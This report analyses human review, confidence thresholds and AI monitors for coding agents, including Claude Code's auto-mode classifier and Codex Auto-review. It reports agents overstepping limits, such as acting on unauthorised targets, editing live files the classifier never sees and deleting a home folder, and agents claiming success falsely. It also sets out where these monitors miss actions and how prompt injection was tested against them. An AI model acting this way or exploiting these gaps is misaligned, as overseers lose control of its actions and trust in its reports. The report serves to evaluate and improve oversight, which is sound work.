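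*Identifying mislabelled samples* compares people with models, but many laboratories would prefer to combine them. *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021) tested this combination on 510 sets of results, with sample swaps simulated at a rate of 50%. Staff saw the model's prediction and the results behind it, then made the final decision.

| | Model alone | Staff deciding with the model's advice |
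|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 81.2% |
| Swaps caught (sensitivity) | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Correct samples passed (specificity) | 94.5% | 88.6% |

If half of the 510 sets were swaps, the model alone caught about 231 of them, and staff who had its advice caught about 188. Staff therefore missed about 43 more swaps by overruling the model than they gained by catching ones it had missed. They also stopped about twice as many correct samples as the model alone.

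In practice, swaps are much rarer than in this test. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in 1,000 samples, which they consider too low. At that rate, 100,000 samples would include 100 swaps. The model would catch 91 of them and hold about 5,500 correct samples, while the supervised version would catch 74 and hold about 11,400. The staff would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because they are likely to be more alert when every second sample is a swap than when they might go weeks without seeing one.

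Detecting a swap requires weighing several numbers at once, which suits a statistical model. A person may have a greater advantage when the decision depends on something outside the data, such as what a customer agreed to by phone.

### What review is worth keeping

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't by itself make them more careful. Yan's third group set standing rules for four kinds of action before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, because "never" rules removed some actions before anyone saw them, but the third group also blocked less overreach overall.

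The remaining decisions therefore have to be larger as well as fewer, so that the reviewer has something to judge. Reading prompts for the forty tool calls in the invoice repair would take nearly seven minutes at ten seconds each. The owner could instead spend that time reviewing the finished change once, with a few invoices calculated before and after it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The difference doesn't prove that slower reading helps, because finding an error can itself take time, but a reviewer with seven uninterrupted minutes can at least test the code.

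Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that marks the assumptions in an agent's plan, shows the evidence for each and lets the developer reject them individually. In a trial with 16 developers, participants using Waypoint directed more of their comments at what the software should do and how to verify it. They took longer than with the agents' ordinary plan modes and felt more in control. The researchers didn't plant errors in the agents' plans, so the trial doesn't establish whether the developers caught more mistakes.

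Individual actions still need automatic checks, because a review of the finished work comes too late for some of them. A person should approve the few actions that are both serious and irreversible. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even in auto mode.

Operators can test whether these reviews work by planting errors in the material being reviewed, as the vendor did with the testers' prompts. They might put a false assumption in a plan and make sure that nothing runs if the reviewer approves it. Twenty planted errors can be enough to identify a poor reviewer. Someone who catches 3 of them has a true catch rate between about 3% and 38%, with 95% confidence, while someone who catches 16 has one between about 56% and 94%.

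Seeded errors may also improve attention if reviewers learn the results. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden errors fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may account for part of that. The effect of a single visible failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. Those numbers are small, but they are a reason to plant errors regularly rather than test reviewers once a year. If a reviewer catches only 3 of 20 seeded errors, the operator should set the automatic limits as if there were no human review.

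## Confidence thresholds: releasing what the system is sure of

Reviewers have limited time, so it makes sense to send them the outputs most likely to be wrong and release the rest. A confidence threshold releases an output only if its estimated probability of being right exceeds a set value. It requires only that estimate, whereas most laboratory rules check for a particular fault, such as burst red cells.

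Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction: a model answers if it is confident enough and otherwise defers. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) defines coverage as the share of cases the model answers, and risk as the error rate among those answers. For a release system, these are the release rate and the error rate among released outputs. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage, showing how the error rate changes as the system releases more outputs.

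### A blood-count model at two thresholds

*Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) gives enough figures to plot part of such a curve. The researchers marked 30.9% of 63,201 blood counts from a hospital in southern Thailand as unfit for automatic release, because the sample had abnormal white cells or platelet clumps, or because the analyser's breakdown of white-cell types differed too much from a manual count. The best of their three models, XGBoost, adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They tested it on 12,641 samples at two thresholds, meant to catch 95% and 97.5% of the unfit results. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

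| | Results released | Escapes | Error rate among releases | False holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's existing rules | 4,409 (35%) | 432 | 9.8% | 4,756 |
| Model, stricter threshold | 6,118 (48%) | 97 | 1.6% | 2,712 |
| Model, looser threshold | 7,308 (58%) | 194 | 2.7% | 1,619 |
| No checks | 12,641 (100%) | 3,908 | 30.9% | 0 |

At either threshold, the model released more results than the rules did and missed fewer errors. The advantage may be somewhat smaller in practice. The model's catch rates were 95.04% and 97.52%, so close to the targets that the team probably chose the thresholds using the test samples. The study also covered only one hospital and left out delta checks.

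*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a similar system for biochemistry, which passed 88.14% of reports in a double-blind trial with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. The median turnaround time fell from 89 to 68 minutes. The review recommends that future studies report false releases and false holds separately, because a false hold mainly delays a report, while a false release can mislead a doctor.

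### Setting the threshold by cost

The right threshold depends on what a review costs and what an escaped error costs. Suppose a review costs *c* and catches every error, an escaped error loses *L*, and an output has probability *p* of being right. Releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and reviewing it costs *c*. Releasing is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, if the probabilities are accurate, this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. Chow's rule, a much older version of the idea, has a classifier withhold its prediction when its confidence is too low for the costs involved (*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, 2026).

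If a review costs $5 and releasing an error costs $500, the confidence threshold is 0.99. If releasing an error costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.9999. By the rule of three, supporting the second threshold takes about 30,000 reviews that find no error. Those reviews cost $150,000, although an operator who already reviews everything collects this evidence as part of that work.

The rule compares the cost of reviewing one more output with the cost of releasing it, so the average error rate can be misleading. In the Thai study, loosening the threshold released 1,190 more results, of which 97 (8.2%) were unfit for release. That is three times the average error rate at the looser threshold. The looser threshold saves money only if releasing an unfit result costs less than about 12 reviews.

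Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only a share *s* of them, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*sL*). With a $500 loss and the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.93. It falls because a review that misses most errors is worth less, not because the outputs are safer. An output released at 0.93 confidence still carries an expected loss of about $35, so a better check, or not taking the action at all, may be cheaper than either releasing the output or sending it to review.

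The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that outputs given a 90% chance of being right are right about 90% of the time. An agent might report a probability of 0.9999 but be right only 99% of the time. If each error costs $50,000, releasing an output without review saves $5 in review costs but adds an expected loss of $500.

### Conformal risk control

An operator can also choose a threshold without trusting the probabilities. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, needs only a score that tends to be higher for riskier actions and a set of past cases with known outcomes. For agent actions, it works as follows:

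1. Collect *n* past actions, score each for risk, and record which were harmful.
2. For each possible threshold τ, count the harmful actions that score τ or less. These are the ones the system would have released. Call this count *k*.
3. Calculate (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).
4. Choose the highest τ for which the result is no more than α, the chosen error budget.

Adding 1 counts the next action as a harmful release, which is the worst case. If the next action comes from the same source as the past ones, it is no more likely to be a harmful release than any of them. The chance that it is both harmful and released is therefore at most α, averaged over the possible sets of past actions.

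Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied the method to agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry. With a 5% budget, the formula allows at most 52 harmful releases among 1,075 past actions. The method set a threshold of 0.952 and released 89.95% of the actions in the reported test. Harmful releases made up 2.42% of all actions, well within the budget.

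The threshold can stay within the budget and still be a poor choice. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the same system released 85.77% of actions, and harmful releases were 0.56% of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.952 released about 45 more actions, about 20 of them harmful. Feng and colleagues prefer the higher threshold because it releases more. By the cost rule, it is worth using only if a harmful action costs less than about two and a quarter reviews.

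The guarantee also doesn't cover actions that are released after the threshold holds them. In another of their tests, a second model decided what to do with the held actions. At the same 0.952 threshold, harmful releases rose to 5.67% of all actions, which was over the budget. If both tests used the same 1,075 actions, about 36 more were released, and about 35 of those were harmful.

The budget has to be smaller than the share of actions that are harmful to begin with. If only 0.1% are harmful, a 5% budget allows every action to be released. A very small budget requires many past cases: with a budget (α) of 0.01%, the method releases nothing until it has at least 9,999. The rule of three requires 30,000 because it gives 95% confidence, whereas the conformal guarantee holds only on average.

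Operators often care more about the share of released actions that are harmful than about harmful releases as a share of all actions. If the system releases half of all actions, and 5% of all actions are harmful releases, then 10% of released actions are harmful. The original method can't guarantee this rate because its proof requires that a stricter threshold never makes the error measure worse. A stricter threshold can raise the error rate among released actions if it holds back a larger share of the sound actions than of the harmful ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to this case by adding a margin, which is larger when leaving out one past case moves the threshold further. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a version in which the chosen threshold meets the target with a stated probability,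 such as 95%.

Sometimes no threshold meets the target. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) applied a related method to eight question-answering benchmarks. With a 5% error limit, the method released 71.7% of answers on the benchmark of grade-school maths problems and none on the other seven. The limit had to reach 20% before the method released some answers on all eight.

An overall guarantee can also allow a high error rate among the riskiest outputs. Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 fields, of which 50 are payment recipients and the rest are descriptions. A 1% limit allows ten errors, and all ten could be wrong recipients, which would affect a fifth of the payments. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore gives each kind of field its own confidence threshold and error limit, and pools the high-risk kinds that have too few examples.

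All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones. A model update, a new app or an attacker who looks for actions with misleadingly low scores can break that assumption. Feng and colleagues give more weight to past actions from the apps people are now using, and they keep steps from the same task together when dividing the data. They don't claim this restores the full guarantee.

### How well agents predict their own success

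In the Thai study, the model's three most influential inputs were warning flags that the analyser produced by measuring the sample. The team also checked the model against manual review. An agent's confidence, by contrast, is often just the answer it gives when asked how sure it is. If it has misunderstood the request, the same misunderstanding can make it confident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' estimates of success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. For each of three models, one agent attempted the task and another built on the same model estimated the chance of success, both before the attempt and after reading the finished code.

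They also measured how well the estimates separated successes from failures using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
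| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and reading the finished code didn't help them tell good work from bad. With only 100 tasks, the small drops in AUROC could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewing agent. GPT and Claude usually became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell about as much on tasks they solved as on tasks they failed.

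Agents' confidence was a better guide to correctness on research questions. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models search the web for answers and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70.

Li and colleagues found that the agents often abandoned one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs. Confidence in an abandoned line is weak evidence about the final answer. A research agent may also be better able to judge its answer than a code reviewer is to judge a code change, because the agent can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, while a plausible code change can still fail tests the reviewer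 hasn't seen.

A confidence score from the end of a run can help decide whether to release a finished report, but it comes too late to stop a payment the agent made at step ten. Li and colleagues recommend using this final score to decide whether the agent should start again. For work that changes files or records, the score can control release only if the agent works on a copy first, as with a before-and-after check.

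Training may provide an earlier signal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents attempt tasks repeatedly, and training scores their confidence at each step against whether the attempt eventually succeeds. Agents earn the highest expected reward by reporting the true probability of success. This training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal in several environments. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates confidence from the record of the whole run. Earlier methods typically used only the final action.

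Even an accurate estimate doesn't ensure a sensible decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked whether to act on it or pass it to a person. GPT-5-mini passed half its decisions to a person when the stated accuracy was about 53%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the fitted figure for the same split was over 100%, so it would usually defer even when the prediction was certain to be right. Without the accuracy figure, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

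Stating the costs helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as a referral, the right threshold was 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was given the costs and more time to reason. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, made almost no errors after training on worked examples of the calculation, but its share of correct decisions fell to about 84% when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, because it made one up. Comparing a probability with a threshold is simple arithmetic, so leaving that step to ordinary software is safer.

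### Adding irreversibility and a spending limit

Published escalation rules combine confidence with other conditions. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends passing an action to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if it is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend on its own. *Think Before You Act* (2026) requires escalation if a rule forbids the action, if nobody can undo it, or if the agent is unsure whether the action is allowed, but it sets no spending limit. The agent must also give the reviewer its proposed action, the rule that stopped it and its reasoning.

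As with laboratory rules, any one of these conditions is enough to hold the action, so high confidence can't override the others. Suppose the agent in the refund example proposes to send €840 instead of €84, with 99.5% confidence that this is right. If a review costs €5 and the whole payment is at risk, the cost rule sets the threshold at 1 − 5/840, or about 99.4%. The payment passes that rule but is still held because it exceeds the €200 spending limit. The limit should also apply to the running total, since ten payments of €84 would add up to €840.

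The irreversibility condition is useful when nobody can estimate the loss reliably. If *L* could be anything from $1,000 to the value of the company, the cost rule gives no usable threshold. Requiring approval for every irreversible action avoids the need for a threshold.

An operator can also set the threshold to fit the amount of review available. *LEASH* (2026) sets thresholds so that a chosen share of tasks moves from a weaker agent to a stronger one, and the same method would work for human reviewers. It bases them on the highest uncertainty score in each task, because a single step over the limit triggers the handover. A threshold that stopped 5% of individual steps would hand over far more than 5% of tasks, since a task with many steps has many chances to exceed it.

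### How far a threshold can be trusted

Thresholds are easy to run, and an operator can tighten one by changing a single number. They can also catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, if the score falls when something looks unusual. The Thai model shows the benefit of combining many weak signals, since it made far fewer false holds than the hospital's fixed rules.

A confidence threshold can't catch an error when the agent is sure its output is right, and such errors were common in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. In 62% of predictions for tasks that failed, the agent estimated the chance of success at 70% or more. Agents can be equally sure that they have finished work they never did.

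Recalibration only partly solves this. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to match its past results reduced its average calibration error to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change how the tasks are ranked, so it can't make the estimates better at separating good code from bad. Because the model succeeded on 35% of tasks and its estimates barely distinguished good code from bad, most corrected estimates would be close to 35%. A threshold of 0.99 would then be safe, but it would release almost nothing, and people would still have to review nearly all the code.

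Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs worked better for some models. This cut the share of failed tasks that the agent confidently predicted would succeed from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. For Claude, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, which could still be chance. For GPT, the new instructions lowered all the estimates by about the same amount and didn't improve the ranking.

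A high probability of success also doesn't show that an agent is permitted to take an action. When Claude chose a role with full administrative control to read billing data, it could have been correct that the role would work and still have lacked permission to use it. The phone system instead scores the risk of harm, judging each action against the user's original goal and ignoring any instructions that appear on the screen. In tests by Feng and colleagues, removing this protection raised harmful releases from 1.30% to 5.58% of all actions at a threshold of 0.7. A fixed permission rule is still safer where someone can write one, because it doesn't depend on a score.

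Small risks add up over a long task, as small hold rates do. If errors are independent, each step of a forty-step run needs about a 99.975% chance of being right for the whole run to have a 99% chance of containing no error. Supporting that per-step figure takes about 12,000 error-free steps. The calculation is too pessimistic when an agent notices and corrects its own mistakes, and steps that only read files may do no harm. If only five of the forty steps change anything, each of those five needs about a 99.8% chance of being right, which takes about 1,500 error-free steps to support.

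## Monitors: a second model judges each action

A monitor is a separate model that judges an agent's proposed actions or its record of actions. Operators may want one because an agent is often a poor judge of its own work. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent's job is to finish the task, so it may treat a permission check as an obstacle. A monitor avoids this conflict because it only has to decide whether the action should run.

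### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to its monitor, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, each action goes through these steps:

1. File reads, searches and other built-in tools that can't change anything run at once, as do commands that match one of the user's narrow allow-rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. Anthropic's reason is that people can review these edits later through version control, the software that records changes to code.
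3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

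The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the output of most tools, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate program scans those outputs and adds a warning for the agent if something looks like an attack.

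Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the prose and the outputs made it worse at spotting actions that went too far, possibly because a shorter record is easier to judge. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Suppose an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned. Without the outputs, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

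The classifier's instructions tell it to judge an action by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier considers what the script does. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In the current version, Anthropic ranks the rules. A few block an action whatever the user wants, while the rest can be overridden by a listed exception or by a message that specifically describes the action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

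Agents that delegate work need additional checks. A helper agent receives its instructions from the main agent, and the helper's monitor treats those instructions as a user's request, so any task the main agent invents appears fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the helper starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's real messages. It also checks the helper's actions as they happen and reviews the whole record at the end. If that last review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the helper's report, with a warning attached.

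### What the second stage saves and what it misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Sound actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

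The second stage removes about 95% of the false holds but more than doubles the misses. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the second stage prevents about 810 false holds and lets about one more harmful action through. When Zhongshan Hospital widened its limits, it avoided only about 20 false holds for each additional problem report it missed, but more than 8% of its reports had problems, compared with 0.1% of the actions in this example.

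In auto mode, a false hold usually makes the agent retry once and takes no human time, so it does less harm than a false hold in a laboratory. The second stage would therefore not be worth using for an operator who thinks one harmful action is worse than 800 retries. Anthropic has to choose one setting for users with very different amounts at stake.

The classifier missed about nine of 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its 17% miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, just as the Bellvitge laboratory's 43 known errors excluded unnoticed errors.

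Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which proposes a change to shared code), and the classifier counted this as permission for a force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

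According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation, telling Claude "you can force-push" does not remove the block on a force-push, because the message doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, while a prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it. However, the classifier rereads the prohibition from the conversation at each check, so it can be lost if Claude Code drops old messages to shorten a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

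In a later test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

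Because the attacks were held out, this is good evidence that the changes did more than fix the examples Apollo had shared. It doesn't show that the 17% has also fallen to 7% or below. Apollo wrote its attacks to look for weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate on real work. A user's ambiguous remark is a different problem from an inserted attack, and more information about the repository wouldn't necessarily resolve the ambiguity.

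### Changes to auto mode since August

By late November 2026, auto mode had become the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan and provider, with exceptions such as organisations under a US health-privacy configuration. The classifier now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers run the check as part of the agent's model request, and if the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

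Other changes loosen the checks. In March the default rules blocked pushing directly to a project's main branch. Now the agent may push there, although the classifier still checks what the push contains. In March Claude Code also ended an unattended run, which has no user to ask, when it reached either limit on blocks. Now it refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue. A few mistaken blocks therefore no longer end an overnight run, but an agent that repeatedly attempts forbidden actions also keeps running with nobody watching.

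The March and Apollo figures predate these changes, so they describe earlier versions of the product.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies first on its sandbox, and its monitor, Auto-review, considers only requests to leave it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
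| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| – denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Of the 720 requests that would have interrupted someone under manual approval, three did so with Auto-review. The release rate is 99.93% for all actions and 99.0% for those reviewed.

These figures measure how little Auto-review interrupts people, but not whether the seven denials were right or any of the 713 approvals were wrong. When OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, it approved 99.1% of them. Some of those users presumably clicked without reading, so the reviewer may have been right not to approve some of the remaining 0.9%.

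To measure what the reviewer catches, OpenAI used test sets that were mostly synthetic, because ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions.

| Test set | Share denied (recall) |
|---|---|
| Overreach: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running remote code, leaking secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, with destructive deletion and data tampering added | 90.2% |
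| MonitoringBench [Hard], scored by run | 96.1% |

The 99.3% excludes deletion and tampering, the two kinds of attack on which the reviewer did worst. If the five kinds had equal numbers of cases, recall on those two would be about 77%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the cases the reviewer allowed were mostly not serious enough to stop, and that researchers often agreed with it. If so, the test set's labels were too strict. The overall 90.2% is still more relevant to an operator whose main worry is deleted data.

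The 96.1% isn't comparable with the other figures, because OpenAI counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. If its errors were independent, a reviewer that caught only two thirds of harmful actions would catch about 96% of runs that contained three of them. One or two of those actions might already have taken effect by the time the reviewer rejected one.

The reviewer has more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve a low-risk action by itself, or a high-risk one if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

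The code editor Cursor has a monitor also called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it can read files in the user's workspace because a command may run a script that the monitor needs to check. Reading a script also exposes the monitor to any text in it. OpenAI's testers found that the company's reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving a command. Anthropic accepts a less informed classifier to reduce that risk.

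Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the monitor allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this to mean that the policy was unclear and tightened it. Running each case once and averaging the results would hide this inconsistency.

Cursor's monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. In OpenAI's snapshot, the monitor blocked 1% of the actions it reviewed. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions include a block. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each vendor sends a different selection of actions to its monitor and counts a different unit.

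Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran Claude Code and Codex against the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. In Claude Code, no attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on, and only 0.09% (about two of 2,160 attempts) succeeded with it off. The monitor therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the result is much stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. In Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%, though the sandbox accounts for some of it.

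OpenAI has since changed Auto-review. Anthropic noted on 7 August that a new version released the week before could alter the result. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) records a Codex update of 5 August that gave Auto-review safer defaults for models with strong hacking abilities. The recall figures above date from April, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

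### 128 ambiguous requests

Vendors choose their own test sets, so an outside test is valuable even if it covers a narrow problem. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim was clear but the exact target often wasn't. The requests covered four kinds of task: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For each task, the researchers varied how precisely the user named the target, how many items the wording could cover, and whether the systems were low-impact or high-impact, which produced 128 requests in total.

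A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The system also held jobs with similar names that the user hadn't authorised the agent to touch. For each request, the researchers used the ticket number, owner and environment to define in advance which items the agent could change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the tasks in isolated containers with mock command-line tools.

The agent took 253 state-changing actions, of which 142 were unsafe because they affected something outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of these unsafe actions (81.0%, 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

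| Route | Unsafe, allowed | Unsafe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Safe, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project (no classifier) | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Actions the classifier judged | 64 | 27 | 47 | 22 |
| All actions | 115 | 27 | 89 | 22 |

The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions that reached it and 31.9% of the safe ones, so on these tasks a block gave almost no information about whether the agent had the right target. The figure for safe actions is somewhat inflated, because the agent sometimes retried a blocked group of commands one by one and each new block counted separately.

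The classifier was stricter in high-impact environments, where it missed 74.7% of unsafe actions instead of 88.1%, but false holds rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts more to the size of an action than to its target. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named one item and 77.6% when the request covered a loosely described group. This evidence is weaker because the confidence intervals overlap and the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

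Overall, auto mode made little difference. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% without it, a difference of about four tasks out of 128. Each request was run only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

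A monitor's miss rate depends on the work it judges. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that someone had recognised as wrong, such as an unrequested force-push, and the danger is often visible in the command itself. Ji and colleagues designed their tasks so that a safe command and an unsafe one could differ only in the name of a job. To tell them apart, the classifier needed to know who owned the job, but Claude Code removes the tool outputs that contained this information.

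Laboratory limits miss swapped tubes for a similar reason, and a delta check helps by adding the patient's earlier result. In auto mode, an operator can similarly have ordinary software look up a job's owner and pass the answer to the classifier through a field that Claude Code now provides for notes from the application. Claude Code also checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

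How much the 81% miss rate matters depends on an operator's tasks. Staff who manage shared systems all day have more reason for concern than someone repairing an invoice program on a laptop. If a quarter of the harmful actions were ambiguous cases with an 81% miss rate and the rest had a 17% miss rate, the monitor would miss 33% overall. If only one in twenty were ambiguous, it would miss about 20%.

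The test was limited to one agent model, four kinds of synthetic task and the April 2026 version of auto mode. Claude Opus judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic's current list of blocked actions includes changes to a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named, which closely matches several of the test's tasks, so the 81% shouldn't be read as the current version's score.

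### What never reaches the monitor

The 51 unsafe file edits are a different kind of failure, because no improvement to the classifier could have stopped them. The share of harmful actions that a monitor stops is

share stopped = share that reaches the monitor × share it catches of those

In the stress test, 91 of the 142 unsafe actions (64%) reached the classifier. It caught 27 of those 91 (30%), or 19% of all unsafe actions. Even a perfect classifier would have stopped only 64%, because the other 51 actions never reached it.

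Most of the unsafe edits happened when the agent was deleting stored files. The container's project folder held a file that listed those stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, it edited the list directly with the tool it had, and auto mode treated this as ordinary coding. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent wasn't trying to avoid the classifier.

Anthropic's reason for leaving project edits unreviewed makes sense for source code. A wrong line in the invoice program does nothing until someone runs it, and version control can restore the old one. These protections are unreliable when a file controls a live system, because the edit can take effect at once and other people may act on the result. Such an edit is no longer reversible by Waghmare and Sufi's test, even if the old file still exists.

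Ordinary projects probably have fewer of these files than the stress test did, and agents can usually find the right tool. But in late November the exemption was still in place, except for a list of protected paths. An operator who keeps live configuration in a project folder can move it elsewhere or write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before changing it. Anthropic also offers a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, including those an allow-rule would have released, but it doesn't cover direct file edits.

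The same formula applies to Codex, where 92.8% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot never reached the reviewer. The sandbox limits the damage those actions can do, but the agent can still delete or corrupt work in any folder it can write to. If 80% of harmful actions involved leaving the sandbox, the reviewer, with its 90.3% recall, would stop about 72% of all harmful actions.

Users can also switch a monitor off. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. While trying to set up a temporary directory, the model changed the setting that records the home folder's location, then deleted the user's home folder by mistake. This happened most commonly with full access, where neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was on. The pattern is consistent with the two controls helping, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing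 how many people use full access. In May, OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer and Auto-review as an option.

### When the model may be working against its overseers

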